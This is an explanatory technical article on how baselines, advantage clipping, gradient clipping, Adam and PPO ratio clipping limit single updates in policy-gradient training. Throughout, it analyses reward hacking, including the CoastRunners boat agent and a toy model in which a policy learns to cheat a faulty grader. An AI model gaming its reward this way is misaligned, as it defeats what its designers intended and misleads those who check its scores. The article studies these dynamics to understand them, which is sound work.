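# Baselines, advantage clipping and other limits on single updates in policy-gradient training, and what they do about reward hacking

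## How one sample gets its weight in a policy-gradient update

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task, a scoring rule grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Policy-gradient methods make this adjustment directly by raising or lowering the probability of whatever the program just did. Researchers have long used them for game-playing agents, and developers now also use them late in the training of large language models, where the score comes from a network that imitates human judgments or from an automatic check of the answer.

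Scores can be noisy or wrong, and one attempt with an extreme score can dominate an update. Practitioners limit that influence by subtracting a reference score, capping rewards, clipping probability ratios, or shrinking the whole update. Most of these techniques were developed to keep training stable. Whether they also help against reward hacking, where a model collects a high score without achieving what its designers wanted, depends partly on where in the update each limit acts.

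### The REINFORCE update

The policy is the model in training, viewed as a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, each action is a token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt, such as a full answer to a prompt or a whole game, and the reward is its score. In each round of training, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the scoring rule gives each a reward, and the optimizer updates the model's parameters in one or more steps.

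Ronald Williams published the first policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. In modern notation one step is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, α is the learning rate (the step size), N is the number of rollouts, and π(yᵢ) is the policy's probability of rollout yᵢ. Aᵢ is the advantage, the rollout's reward minus a reference score called the baseline. The last term, the gradient of the log-probability, is the direction in parameter space that makes the rollout more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, a negative one moves them the opposite way, and an advantage of zero leaves them unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, explains that Williams made the algorithm's name an acronym of these parts. The "nonnegative factor" is the learning rate, the "offset reinforcement" is the reward minus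 its baseline, and the "characteristic eligibility" is the gradient of the log-probability.

The logarithm corrects for common rollouts being sampled more often than rare ones, because the gradient of log π(y) equals the gradient of π(y) divided by π(y). The average over many samples therefore points in the direction that raises the expected reward. The division also gives a rare rollout a large weight when it is sampled. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected update unchanged and can make individual updates less noisy.

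A rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the update is also a sum over tokens. Algorithms without a learned value function (a network that predicts the reward from a partial answer) give every token of a rollout the same advantage. If a model cheats in the last line of an answer and the answer scores well, the update reinforces the tokens in the harmless opening sentences with the same weight as those in the last line.

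### The factors in a sample's weight

Generating rollouts is expensive, so developers often take several optimizer steps on one batch. From the second step on, the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the rollouts, and the update needs a correction for the difference. With that correction, one token contributes

share of the batch × probability ratio × advantage × ∇ log π(token)

to the gradient. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) arrives at nearly the same product for GRPO, group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that compares several rollouts of the same prompt.

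The advantage has no built-in limit. It stays small when the reward is either 0 or 1, but a game score or a learned scoring network can produce values far outside the usual range. Most of the limits on single updates therefore act on the advantage or the reward it is computed from. A reward cap limits the score, a baseline is subtracted from it, group normalization divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards, and advantage clipping limits the result. Rules that discount suspected cheating also change the advantage, by lowering it directly or by lowering the reward for particular rollouts.

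The probability ratio is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. It equals 1 at the first step on a batch. Lambert gives one to four steps per batch as common practice, while DAPO, a GRPO variant, takes 16, as Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) note in *Two Clocks*. Each step that raises a token's probability also raises its ratio, and so its weight in the next step. The ratio varies most for unlikely tokens. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* derives a variance proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability, and its measurements fit an exponent of 1.90. Training methods limit the ratio by masking or capping. Masking removes the gradient from a sample beyond the threshold; PPO (proximal policy optimization) masks samples whose ratio has already moved too far in the rewarded direction. Capping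 keeps the sample's gradient but holds its weight at the threshold. Neither has any effect at the first step, because every ratio is still 1.

The size of the log-probability gradient also depends on the sampled token's probability, p. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities. Raising the sampled token's logit changes its log-probability at the rate 1 − p, which is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for one with probability 0.1. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that, under mild assumptions and for a given ratio and advantage, the gradient at every layer lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − p. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, updating only tokens with probabilities below 0.25 shifted the probabilities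 of the most likely tokens more than updating the most likely tokens directly did. *GMTS* (2026) links gradient size to entropy, the spread of the policy's choices, with larger gradients tending to come from tokens sampled where entropy is high.

Few of the standard limits affect this factor. Yang and colleagues compensate for it by reducing the advantage of unlikely tokens, or by updating unlikely and likely tokens in separate passes. The factor matters for reward hacking because a newly discovered exploit is usually improbable, so it can have a large gradient as well as a large advantage. Once training has made the exploit probable, each instance changes the policy less, but there are many more instances.

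The averaging method sets each sample's share of the batch and can change its weight by an order of magnitude. Lambert describes three methods. The first gives every rollout an equal share and divides it among the rollout's tokens, the second gives every token in the batch an equal share, and the third divides by a fixed maximum length. In a batch of seven honest answers of 2,000 tokens each and one exploit of 100 tokens, the exploit gets 12.5 percent of the batch with equal shares per rollout, but 0.7 percent with equal shares per token. Switching from the first method to the second would instead increase the share of a long exploit among short answers.

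### What the optimizer does to the sum

Once the contributions are added up, the optimizer usually changes the total again. Gradient-norm clipping goes back to Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, who wanted to tame gradients that grow exponentially as they pass back through a network's time steps. If g is the gradient, ‖g‖ its length and c a threshold, then

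g stays as it is when ‖g‖ ≤ c, and becomes g · c/‖g‖ when ‖g‖ > c

Gradient-norm clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit c to length c, without changing its direction. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls the practice almost standard in training large language models.

Because the rule applies to the sum, it shrinks every sample's contribution by the same factor. An outlier that triggers the clip therefore keeps its share of the update, and the ordinary rollouts beside it shrink too. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) analyzed this effect in *EasyPPO* for the critic, the network that learns PPO's value function. Smaller mini-batches confine the shrinking to fewer rollouts, so the bound on one outlier's influence over the average clipped gradient is proportional to the mini-batch size m. Smaller mini-batches are also noisier, with a variance proportional to 1/m, so *EasyPPO*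 uses four mini-batches per batch of rollouts. The bound applies to the critic and not the policy, although the joint rescaling works the same way in both.

Gradient clipping can be routine rather than a rare safeguard. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of distillation (training one model on another's outputs or probabilities), the raw norm exceeded the threshold of 1.0 in most training steps, so the clip usually set the gradient's length. Clipping also shortens the gradient regardless of the quality of the samples. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent* (2025) compared PPO with and without clipping on a question-answering task. Training collapsed shortly after its peak without clipping, which delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

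Most language-model training then passes the gradient through the Adam optimizer (Kingma and Ba, 2014). For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and moves the parameter by roughly α · m/√v, where α is the learning rate. If every gradient becomes a hundred times larger, m and √v both grow a hundredfold and the step does not change. The step rarely exceeds α by much. It can be largest when a parameter's gradient has been zero until now, reaching α(1 − β₁)/√(1 − β₂), where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients lose their weight in m and v. With the default values of 0.9 and 0.999, this limit is about 3.2α.

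Suppose a parameter has been receiving gradients of about +1 or −1 at random, and one update then delivers a gradient of 100. The outlier raises √v from 1 to about 3.3. Its contribution to m shrinks by a tenth at each step, so it keeps moving the parameter over the following steps, by about 30α in total. If v had not changed, the total would have been 100α. The increase in v fades far more slowly than the contribution to m, so ordinary gradients move the parameter less for hundreds of updates afterwards. Adam therefore reduces the effect of an outlier without removing it. It also makes gradient sizes an unreliable guide to parameter changes. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cautions that shrinking the expected gradient, or reversing it for one group of rollouts, need not shrink or reverse the resulting parameter update.

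### A batch with one exploit

A small example shows how these limits differ. A batch has eight rollouts, each answering a different prompt with a single action, and all have a baseline of 0.5 and a ratio of 1. Four rollouts get a reward of 1, three get 0, and the eighth gets 10 because its action happens to exploit a fault in the scoring rule. The policy gave the exploit a probability of 0.05 and each of the other actions a probability of 0.5.

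If we use 1 − p as the size of the gradient, each ordinary rollout contributes 0.5 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.03, and the exploit contributes 9.5 × 0.95 / 8 = 1.13. If we add these sizes and ignore direction, the single exploit rollout supplies 84 percent of the gradient.

| Limit | Where it acts | Exploit's share of the gradient | Effect on the exploit's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84% | up |
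| Advantage capped at 2 | advantage | 52% | up |
| Reward capped at 1 | advantage, through the reward | 21% | up |
| All advantages divided by one number | advantage | 84% | up |
| Ratio clipping, first step | probability ratio | 84% | up |
| Whole gradient cut to half its length | sum | 84% | up |
| Detector sets the exploit's reward to 0 | advantage, through the reward | 21% | down |

Ratio clipping starts to matter at the second step. If the first step has doubled the exploit's probability to 0.10, its ratio is 2 and its unclipped contribution rises to 2 × 9.5 × 0.90 / 8 = 2.14, nearly twice what it was. PPO with a threshold of 1.2 would set that contribution to zero until the next batch. The reward cap and the detector leave the exploit with a weight of the same size, but only the detector reverses the direction of the update, and only if it recognizes the exploit.

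Measured gradients can be about as lopsided. Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO and replayed saved checkpoints on identical data with and without ratio clipping. In batches of 4,096 answers, clipping removed about 0.5 percent of the tokens, but the gradient from those tokens alone had more than half the norm of the full gradient. The experiment involved no cheating, so a few volatile tokens can cause this imbalance without it.

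### Reward hacking

The Alignment Forum's *Reward hacking* entry defines the term as optimizing the literal, formal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome the programmers intended. The score that training maximizes is called a proxy reward because it stands in for a goal that is harder to measure.

The standard example of reward hacking is an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners and described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around it. The agent went in wide circles in an isolated lagoon, timing each lap to knock over three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still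 scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

### Outliers and biased rewards

An outlier is a rare sample that moves the policy too far at once. The cause may be a glitch in the grader, an unlucky draw, or a very improbable token with a large advantage. Limiting how far any one sample can move the policy allows ordinary samples to outweigh the outlier over many batches. Similarly, random errors in the reward can be harmless in the long run. If a grader reverses its right-or-wrong verdict with probability q, independently each time, the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers is multiplied by 1 − 2q. As long as q is below one half, the expected update still favors the right answers.

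A biased reward favors the exploit every time the policy samples it. Each of the boat's circles through the lagoon scored more than the same time spent racing, so learning the exploit didn't depend on one extraordinary lap. If one logit controls a policy's choice between an honest action and an exploit, the logit's expected change per update is α · p · (1 − p) · Δ, where α is the learning rate, p is the exploit's probability and Δ is how much more reward it gets. This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so updates favor the exploit on average throughout training. With α = 0.1 and Δ = 1, p rises from 5 to 95 percent in about 500 updates. A cap that halves Δ stretches this to about 1,000 updates, but the policy still learns the exploit. Under Adam, the cap may not even cause a delay, because halving all the gradients does not change the steps.

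The same weakness in limits on single updates appears in training runs that collapse for reasons other than reward hacking. When Li and colleagues removed the ratio clip, their runs eventually collapsed, and the timing fitted a steady drift in one direction better than an accumulation of random noise. A gradient-norm cap of 1.0 did not help. The run with the cap failed after 36,000 answers, while those without it failed after 31,000 to 46,000. Restoring the ratio clip delayed the collapse. But the ratio returns to 1 with each new batch, so the clip limits how much drift a batch can add but does not reverse drift from earlier batches. These runs failed by losing accuracy, but updates that reinforce a persistent exploit would add up across batches in the same way.

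An exploit like the ten-point rollout in the batch of eight can cause both problems. It is an outlier when it first appears, and it becomes a biased reward if the scoring rule keeps giving it high scores. A limit that reduces the effect of its first appearance on the policy may give someone time to notice the fault, or may keep the policy from sampling the exploit again for a long time. The cases that follow test which limits help with which problem.

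## Subtracting a baseline: three actions, one of them a cheat

A rollout counts as good if it scores above the baseline. A rollout that scores 0.8 has a positive advantage if the baseline is 0 and a negative one if the baseline is 0.9, but the expected update is the same with either baseline.

### Why the average update stays the same

Subtracting b from every reward changes the expected gradient by −b times the average of ∇ log π(y). That average is zero:

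Σ π(y) · ∇ log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The factor π(y) cancels, which leaves the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is 1 whatever the parameters are.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved the result for networks of randomly firing units. The proof requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled output, given the input and the current weights. A baseline may therefore depend on the prompt or on past rewards, but not on the answer whose reward it is subtracted from. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, described baselines as control variates. This standard method for estimating an average from random samples subtracts from each sample a quantity whose average is known (here, zero).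 If that quantity rises and falls with the samples, much of the noise cancels.

### Reinforcing failures

The effect on individual updates is easiest to see in a toy model with very few actions. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's earlier training shapes the outcome of reinforcement learning, published one in July 2026. The policy can fail at a task for a reward of 0, do it honestly for 0.8, or cheat for 1. Each of these three actions has its own logit. The rewards represent a model that can honestly solve 80 percent of its tasks and an exploit that works every time.

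Suppose the policy fails with probability 0.50, works honestly with probability 0.45 and cheats with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the grader adds 1 to every score, so the rewards become 1, 1.8 and 2, with an average of 1.41. This doesn't change the task, but without a baseline every sampled action now has a positive weight, including failure. The table gives the change in the logit for failure after one rollout, with a learning rate of 1.

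| Sampled action | Probability | Change without a baseline | Change with a baseline of 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.205 |
| Honest work | 0.45 | −0.90 | −0.195 |
| Cheat | 0.05 | −1.00 | −0.295 |
| Average | | −0.205 | −0.205 |

The average change is the same with and without the baseline, as the proof requires. With the baseline, every possible rollout makes failure less likely, by nearly the same amount. Without it, the variance of the change is about 1,100 times larger, and half of all updates make failure more likely, so the other half have to offset them.

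The damage can also compound. Without a baseline, one sampled failure raises the probability of failure from 50 to 71 percent, which makes another failure the most likely next sample. Williams described this for a unit with two possible outputs and rewards that are always positive. With a baseline of zero, the unit's parameter follows a random walk that drifts toward the better output but has some chance of ending at the worse one. Any baseline between the two rewards ensures that every step moves toward the better output.

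### Four common baselines

Williams used a running average of past rewards as the baseline. After each trial, the new baseline is γ times the latest reward plus (1 − γ) times the old baseline, where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly old rewards lose their influence. This takes almost no computation, but all prompts share the same baseline, so a mediocre answer to an easy prompt can get a positive advantage and a good answer to a hard prompt can get a negative one.

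A learned value function, such as PPO's critic network, can also supply the baseline. If training only subtracts the network's predictions, they can be inaccurate without biasing the expected update. Many algorithms also use the predictions in place of part of the observed reward, and then errors in them can bias the expected update. Greensmith and colleagues therefore treated the two uses as separate techniques.

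The third option is to use the score of a greedy rollout as the baseline. A greedy rollout is the answer the policy produces when it always chooses the most likely token. A sampled answer then has a positive advantage only if it scores higher than the greedy one. In the three-action model, the baseline is 0.8 while honest work is the most likely action, so a cheat has an advantage of 0.2. The baseline jumps to 1 as soon as cheating becomes the most likely action, which gives honest work an advantage of −0.2.

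Developers who sample k answers to each prompt can use the leave-one-out mean, where the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other k − 1. This baseline adapts to the difficulty of the prompt without a second network, and it is independent of the answer it is used for. Subtracting the mean of the whole group, which includes the answer's own reward, gives nearly the same result. Each advantage is then (k − 1)/k times as large, which a larger learning rate can offset. Geodesic notes that the leave-one-out method, known as RLOO, is equivalent to GRPO if GRPO takes a single step per batch and does not divide by the spread of the group's rewards.

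The baseline that minimizes the variance of the gradient is a weighted average of the rewards, with each action weighted by its probability times the squared length of its gradient. None of the four is that baseline. Greensmith and colleagues showed that the plain average can be a worse choice, and that any other baseline adds variance equal to a weighted squared distance from the best one. The weighted average is harder to estimate, and Williams cited simulations in which learning was only slightly faster with it than with the plain average.

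### When the cheat overtakes honest work

With a baseline equal to the policy's average reward, the expected change in an action's logit is its probability times its advantage. The expected change is therefore small for an action the policy rarely tries, even if that action earns the highest reward. The next table shows the expected changes at three stages of the model, with the original rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1.

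| Fail / honest / cheat | Average reward | Push on failing | Push on honest work | Push on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.410 | −0.205 | +0.176 | +0.030 |
| 0.02 / 0.93 / 0.05 | 0.794 | −0.016 | +0.006 | +0.010 |
| 0.01 / 0.50 / 0.49 | 0.890 | −0.009 | −0.045 | +0.054 |

When the policy still fails half the time, the cheat's advantage is 0.59 and honest work's is 0.39. But honest work is nine times as common, so its push is about six times as large. Both become more frequent as failures decline, and honest work gains more. This part of training looks like a model getting better at its job.

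By the time failures are down to 2 percent, the average reward is 0.794, only slightly below the reward for honest work. The advantage of honest work has shrunk to 0.006, while the cheat's is still 0.206. The cheat now gets the larger push even though its probability is still 5 percent, and its share grows relative to honest work.

After that, honest work can even become less likely in absolute terms. Once cheating is more than four times as common as failure, the average reward exceeds 0.8, so honest work has a negative advantage and the update discourages it, as it does failing. If the policy fails in 1 percent of its attempts, this happens when it cheats in just over 4 percent.

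*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed set of behaviors, with one logit for each, and training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. It proves that the probability of every behavior that earns less than the maximum reward goes to zero. If two behaviors share the maximum, the one that starts out more likely keeps becoming more likely relative to the other. In the three-action model, a low initial probability can delay the cheat for a long time, but honest work would keep its lead only if both earned the same reward.

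Their experiments with small language models fit both halves of the proof. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model on a mixture of three behaviors. Each behavior answered questions labeled with years up to a cutoff and refused later ones, and the cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 made up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the data. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled 2025 rewarded the two later cutoffs equally, and the 2025 cutoff, which started out three times as common as the 2026 cutoff, rose to 81 percent of responses. Further training on questions labeled 2026 rewarded only the 2026 cutoff, which rose to 96 percent despite having started with the smallest share. The researchers planted these behaviors deliberately and none involved cheating, so the experiments show that behaviors in a language model can spread as the proof predicts, but not that exploits usually do.

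The result on equal reward also applies to any difference the reward ignores. Geodesic extended the model to motives. One version of the policy completes tasks to help, another completes them for the score, and both succeed equally often in training. Three simulated runs started with different mixtures of the two motives but behaved indistinguishably during training. On new tasks, where the score-seeking version usually failed, only the run that had started with mostly helpful motives did well. The two motives always have the same advantage in training, so no baseline can favor one over the other.

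### A cheat sampled early

Real training uses a finite number of samples, so the size of the group matters. With groups of eight rollouts, starting probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and a leave-one-out baseline, about two thirds of the groups contain no cheat and leave the cheat's logit unchanged. A group with four failures, three honest rollouts and one cheat raises the logit by 0.082, almost three times the expected push of 0.030. These differences average out over many groups when the steps are small, but with large steps the order of the updates starts to matter, because each one changes what the policy will sample next.

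Geodesic simulated this with small groups and a high learning rate, repeating the run many times from each of four starting points. From some of them, runs with identical settings produced very different policies after the same number of steps, depending on which actions the policy sampled in the first few steps. Some starting points looked safe under the exact gradient because the policy was still working honestly at the end of the run. With sampling, the policy could cheat early even from those starting points and then learn to cheat.

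In a companion simulation where two actions earned equal reward, larger groups and smaller steps reduced the spread between runs. These settings would also protect against an unlucky early cheat, because they keep the policy closer to its expected path. But if the run is long enough, the expected path also leads to the cheat. Geodesic suggests testing this by starting the policy at a point where it learns honest work, then increasing the number of updates until it turns sharply toward cheating.

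Geodesic offers the three-action model as an aid to intuition, not as evidence about language models. A real policy has far more than three behaviors, and they share parameters, so an update to one can make another more or less likely. But the competition between a common behavior and a rare one with higher reward does not depend on the exact numbers.

### Committal behavior

For a long time, researchers chose baselines mainly to reduce variance. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested whether baselines also affect training in other ways. The variance depends on the squared distance from the minimum-variance baseline, so baselines 0.5 above and 0.5 below it give equally noisy gradients. If only variance mattered, the two should perform alike.

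The test had three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, much like the model with the cheat. The starting policy chose the worst action 88 percent of the time, the middle one 12 percent and the best one 0.6 percent. Training used natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled action, so it takes very large steps after rare actions. Each baseline was run 15 times. With the higher baseline, every run ended at the best action. With the lower one, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some runs settled on the action worth 0.7. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline itself also settled on that action.

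With a low baseline, most advantages are positive, so the policy repeats whatever it has just done, good or bad, and soon stops trying anything else. Chung and colleagues call this committal behavior. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the policy moves away from its latest action and keeps its entropy for longer. This can slow learning but makes the policy less likely to get stuck. In a simpler test, with two actions worth 1 and 0 and a baseline fixed at −1, the policy settled on the action worth 0 in 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs at three increasing step sizes.

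With the average reward as the baseline, every run in the three-action test reached the best action, though some did so slowly. Late in training, the average reward tends to lie above the minimum-variance baseline, because high-reward actions have become common and their gradients small. The same is true in the three-action model with the cheat. When the action probabilities are 0.02, 0.93 and 0.05, the average reward is 0.794 and the minimum-variance baseline for the ordinary gradient is 0.71. An honest rollout then has an advantage of 0.006 with the average reward and 0.09 with the minimum-variance baseline, about fifteen times as much. Individual honest rollouts therefore reinforce the already common honest action far more with the less noisy minimum-variance baseline, although the expected update is the same.

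In earlier work, Mei and colleagues had put a number on this tendency, the committal rate. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, used it to explain why the average reward works. Suppose that by pure luck the policy samples the same action a at every step. Its probability πₜ(a) approaches 1, and the committal rate measures how fast:

κ = the largest α for which t^α · (1 − πₜ(a)) stays bounded as t grows

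Suppose the policy keeps sampling one action a. Then κ is the largest α for which the probability left for other actions, 1 − πₜ(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α (strictly, the supremum of such α). The threshold for getting stuck on a is κ = 1. The chance that the policy never samples anything else is the product of πₜ(a) over all steps. If the remaining probability shrinks faster than 1/t by some power of t, as 1/t² does, that product stays above zero, and the policy may repeat a bad action forever. If it shrinks no faster than 1/t, the product is zero and the policy is certain to try something else eventually.

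For natural policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline, κ is infinite. Each repetition of an action adds about the same amount to its logit, so the probability of all other actions decays exponentially. With the average reward as the baseline, κ is exactly 1. As the policy concentrates on one action, the average reward approaches that action's reward and its advantage shrinks toward zero, so its logit grows only logarithmically in t.

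Mei and colleagues proved that, with the average reward as baseline and suitable learning rates, natural policy gradient converges to the best action with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, so lower variance cannot explain this result. The proof uses the true average reward, which in practice has to be estimated.

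The policy can also take a very long time to reach the best action. In one simulation with 20 actions and extremely noisy rewards, the best action was worth about 0.97 and the runner-up about 0.95, and the policy initially chose the runner-up 88 percent of the time. The average reward stayed near 0.95 for about eight million updates before the policy switched to the best action.

### What the guarantees mean when cheating pays best

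In all these results, the best action is the one with the highest proxy reward. If the action worth 1 in the experiment by Chung and colleagues were a cheat and the one worth 0.7 were honest work, the runs counted as failures would be those that ended in honest work. Every run with the higher baseline would have learned to cheat, though the cheat started with a probability of 0.6 percent. Likewise, the long plateau in the simulation by Mei and colleagues would be a period of good behavior, and their theorem would imply that it must end.

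Chung and colleagues proved that two remedies work. The first is a baseline between the highest and second-highest rewards. It makes the highest-reward action more likely after every sample, whichever action the policy takes, and the policy converges to that action with probability 1. If a failure earns 0, honest work 0.8 and a cheat 1, such a baseline might be 0.9, which gives advantages of −0.9, −0.1 and +0.1. The algorithm then discourages everything except cheating from the first update on. The second remedy, sampling every action often enough, guarantees the same result with any bounded baseline, but it would also make the policy try the cheat repeatedly.

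A worse baseline would not necessarily be safer, because committal updates lock in whatever the policy samples early, which may be a failure or the cheat. Chung and colleagues also trained an agent to find its way through four rooms with goals of different value, and with their lowest baseline it ended up reaching no goal. In the three-action model with 1 added to every reward and a learning rate of 1, sampling the cheat once raises its probability from 5 to 48 percent without a baseline, but only to 11 percent with the average reward as the baseline. The baseline therefore protects against a single lucky cheat, even though it makes the policy more certain to end up cheating in a long run.

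The baseline also determines how large a penalty for cheating must be. The expected push on the cheat is negative only if its reward is below the average reward of the policy's other rollouts. That average is 0.38 when the policy fails half the time, so a deduction must exceed 0.62 to discourage cheating at once. When the policy fails only 2 percent of the time, the average is 0.78 and a deduction of 0.22 is enough. A deduction of 0.3 would therefore leave early cheats with a positive advantage, but training would still favor honest work in the long run, because the reward would be 0.7 for the cheat and 0.8 for honest work.

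## Clipping the probability ratio: proximal policy optimization

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits a sample's influence through the probability ratio, which training needs as a correction starting with the second optimizer step on a batch.

### Why a reused batch needs the ratio

Take the policy that fails with probability 0.50, works honestly with probability 0.45 and cheats with probability 0.05. Suppose one step changes these to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The old batch now holds too many failures and only half as many cheats as the new policy would produce. Multiplying each sample by its ratio corrects the mismatch, so a failure counts 0.9 times, honest work once and a cheat twice. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and it works because the old probability cancels:

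Σ π_old(a) · [π_new(a) / π_old(a)] · A(a) = Σ π_new(a) · A(a)

The correction is exact only on average. A group of eight rollouts may contain no cheat, and reweighting cannot make up for a missing sample. The further the two policies drift apart, the more the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted samples. Multi-step tasks add another error, because the new policy reaches different situations from the old one and the ratio for a single action does not correct for that.

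### Trust regions

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far a policy can move before this estimate stops being reliable. They measured the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π_old/π_new) over the old policy's actions. If J is the true expected reward, L the estimate from the old policy's samples and D the largest KL divergence in any situation, then

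J(new) ≥ L(new) − C · D, where C = 4γM / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and M is the largest absolute advantage. The two sides are equal when the policy has not moved, so any update that raises the right-hand side also raises the true reward. But with γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times M, and a penalty that large would make the training steps tiny.

The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and maximizes L while keeping the average KL divergence below a fixed limit. It treats the objective as linear and the constraint as quadratic, so the computed step reaches the edge of the allowed region whatever the scale of the advantages. A single advantage of 50 among ordinary ones can dominate the direction of the step but cannot make it longer. This protection takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to solve a constrained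 problem at every update.

### The clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient steps can optimize. For a sample with ratio r and advantage A, PPO maximizes

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function returns r if r is inside the range, and the nearest limit if it is outside. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the range, the sample has its normal weight of r · A. The table shows what happens outside the range.

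| Advantage | Ratio | Which term is smaller | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | clipped, 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | unclipped, 0.5 | +0.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | unclipped, −1.5 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | clipped, −0.8 | 0 |

A sample's gradient is zero once a well-scored action has become over 20 percent more likely, or a badly scored one over 20 percent less likely, because the objective is constant there. If the probability has moved that far in the opposite direction, usually because of other samples in the batch, the gradient pushes it back.

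Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty instead of the clip reached 0.74. With no limit on the ratio, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy far worse than random.

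### The first step on a batch

At the first step every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect, and an advantage of 50 produces a gradient fifty times as large as an advantage of 1. Suppose one logit controls an action with probability 0.05, and training takes plain gradient steps on a single sample with a learning rate of 0.1. With an advantage of 1, the first step raises the probability to 0.055 and the second raises it to 0.060. The ratio is now just above the clipping limit of 1.2, so PPO zeroes the sample's gradient and the probability doesn't change again until the next batch.

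With an advantage of 50, the first step alone raises the probability to 0.86, a ratio of 17. PPO masks the sample from the second step on, but this does not undo the first step. The ratio clip cannot shorten such a jump, though Adam or gradient-norm clipping might. If training takes only one step per batch, the ratio clip never takes effect.

### Bad scores with large ratios

PPO also sets no upper limit on the weight of a sample with a negative advantage and a large ratio. Suppose two rollouts begin an exploit with the same tokens and only one succeeds. Training on the successful rollout makes those tokens more likely, so their ratio rises in both. Once the ratio passes 1.2, PPO masks these tokens in the successful rollout but keeps them in the failed one, where their weight grows with the ratio. At moderate ratios this holds the exploit back. But if a token's probability has risen from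 0.01 to 0.20, its weight in the failed rollout is 20, and that one sample can dominate the update.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent for the video game Honor of Kings. Their system collected games from many older versions of the policy, so very large ratios were possible. Their remedy, dual-clip PPO, adds a second limit c for negative advantages:

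max( min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), c · A )

They set c to 3. With an advantage of −1, a sample has a weight of −2.9 at a ratio of 2.9 and a weight of 0 at a ratio of 3.1, because the objective is constant beyond the limit. The second clip therefore also acts as a mask, which stops one bad sample from dominating the update. But it also removes the gradient that would make an action less likely when that action has become much more likely despite scoring badly.

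The agent won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches against strong human players. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of three other components by adding each separately to a stripped-down version of the agent. They did not test the second clip this way, so the wins are weak evidence of how much it contributed.

### Momentum and reward scale

After clipping removes the whole gradient, Adam keeps moving the policy for several steps because its running average of past gradients takes time to fade. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the policy moves. Each step is β₁/√β₂ times as long as the one before, where β₁ and β₂ are Adam's two decay rates. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the first step after clipping is 92 percent as long as the last step before it, and the fifth is about two thirds as long. Together,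 these five steps move the policy about as far as four steps of the original length.

The calculation describes an extreme case. In a real batch, the clip usually zeroes the gradients of a small share of the tokens, and the gradients of the others may add to the drift or oppose it. But the range of 0.8 to 1.2 only determines when a sample stops contributing to the gradient, and the ratio can still end up well outside that range.

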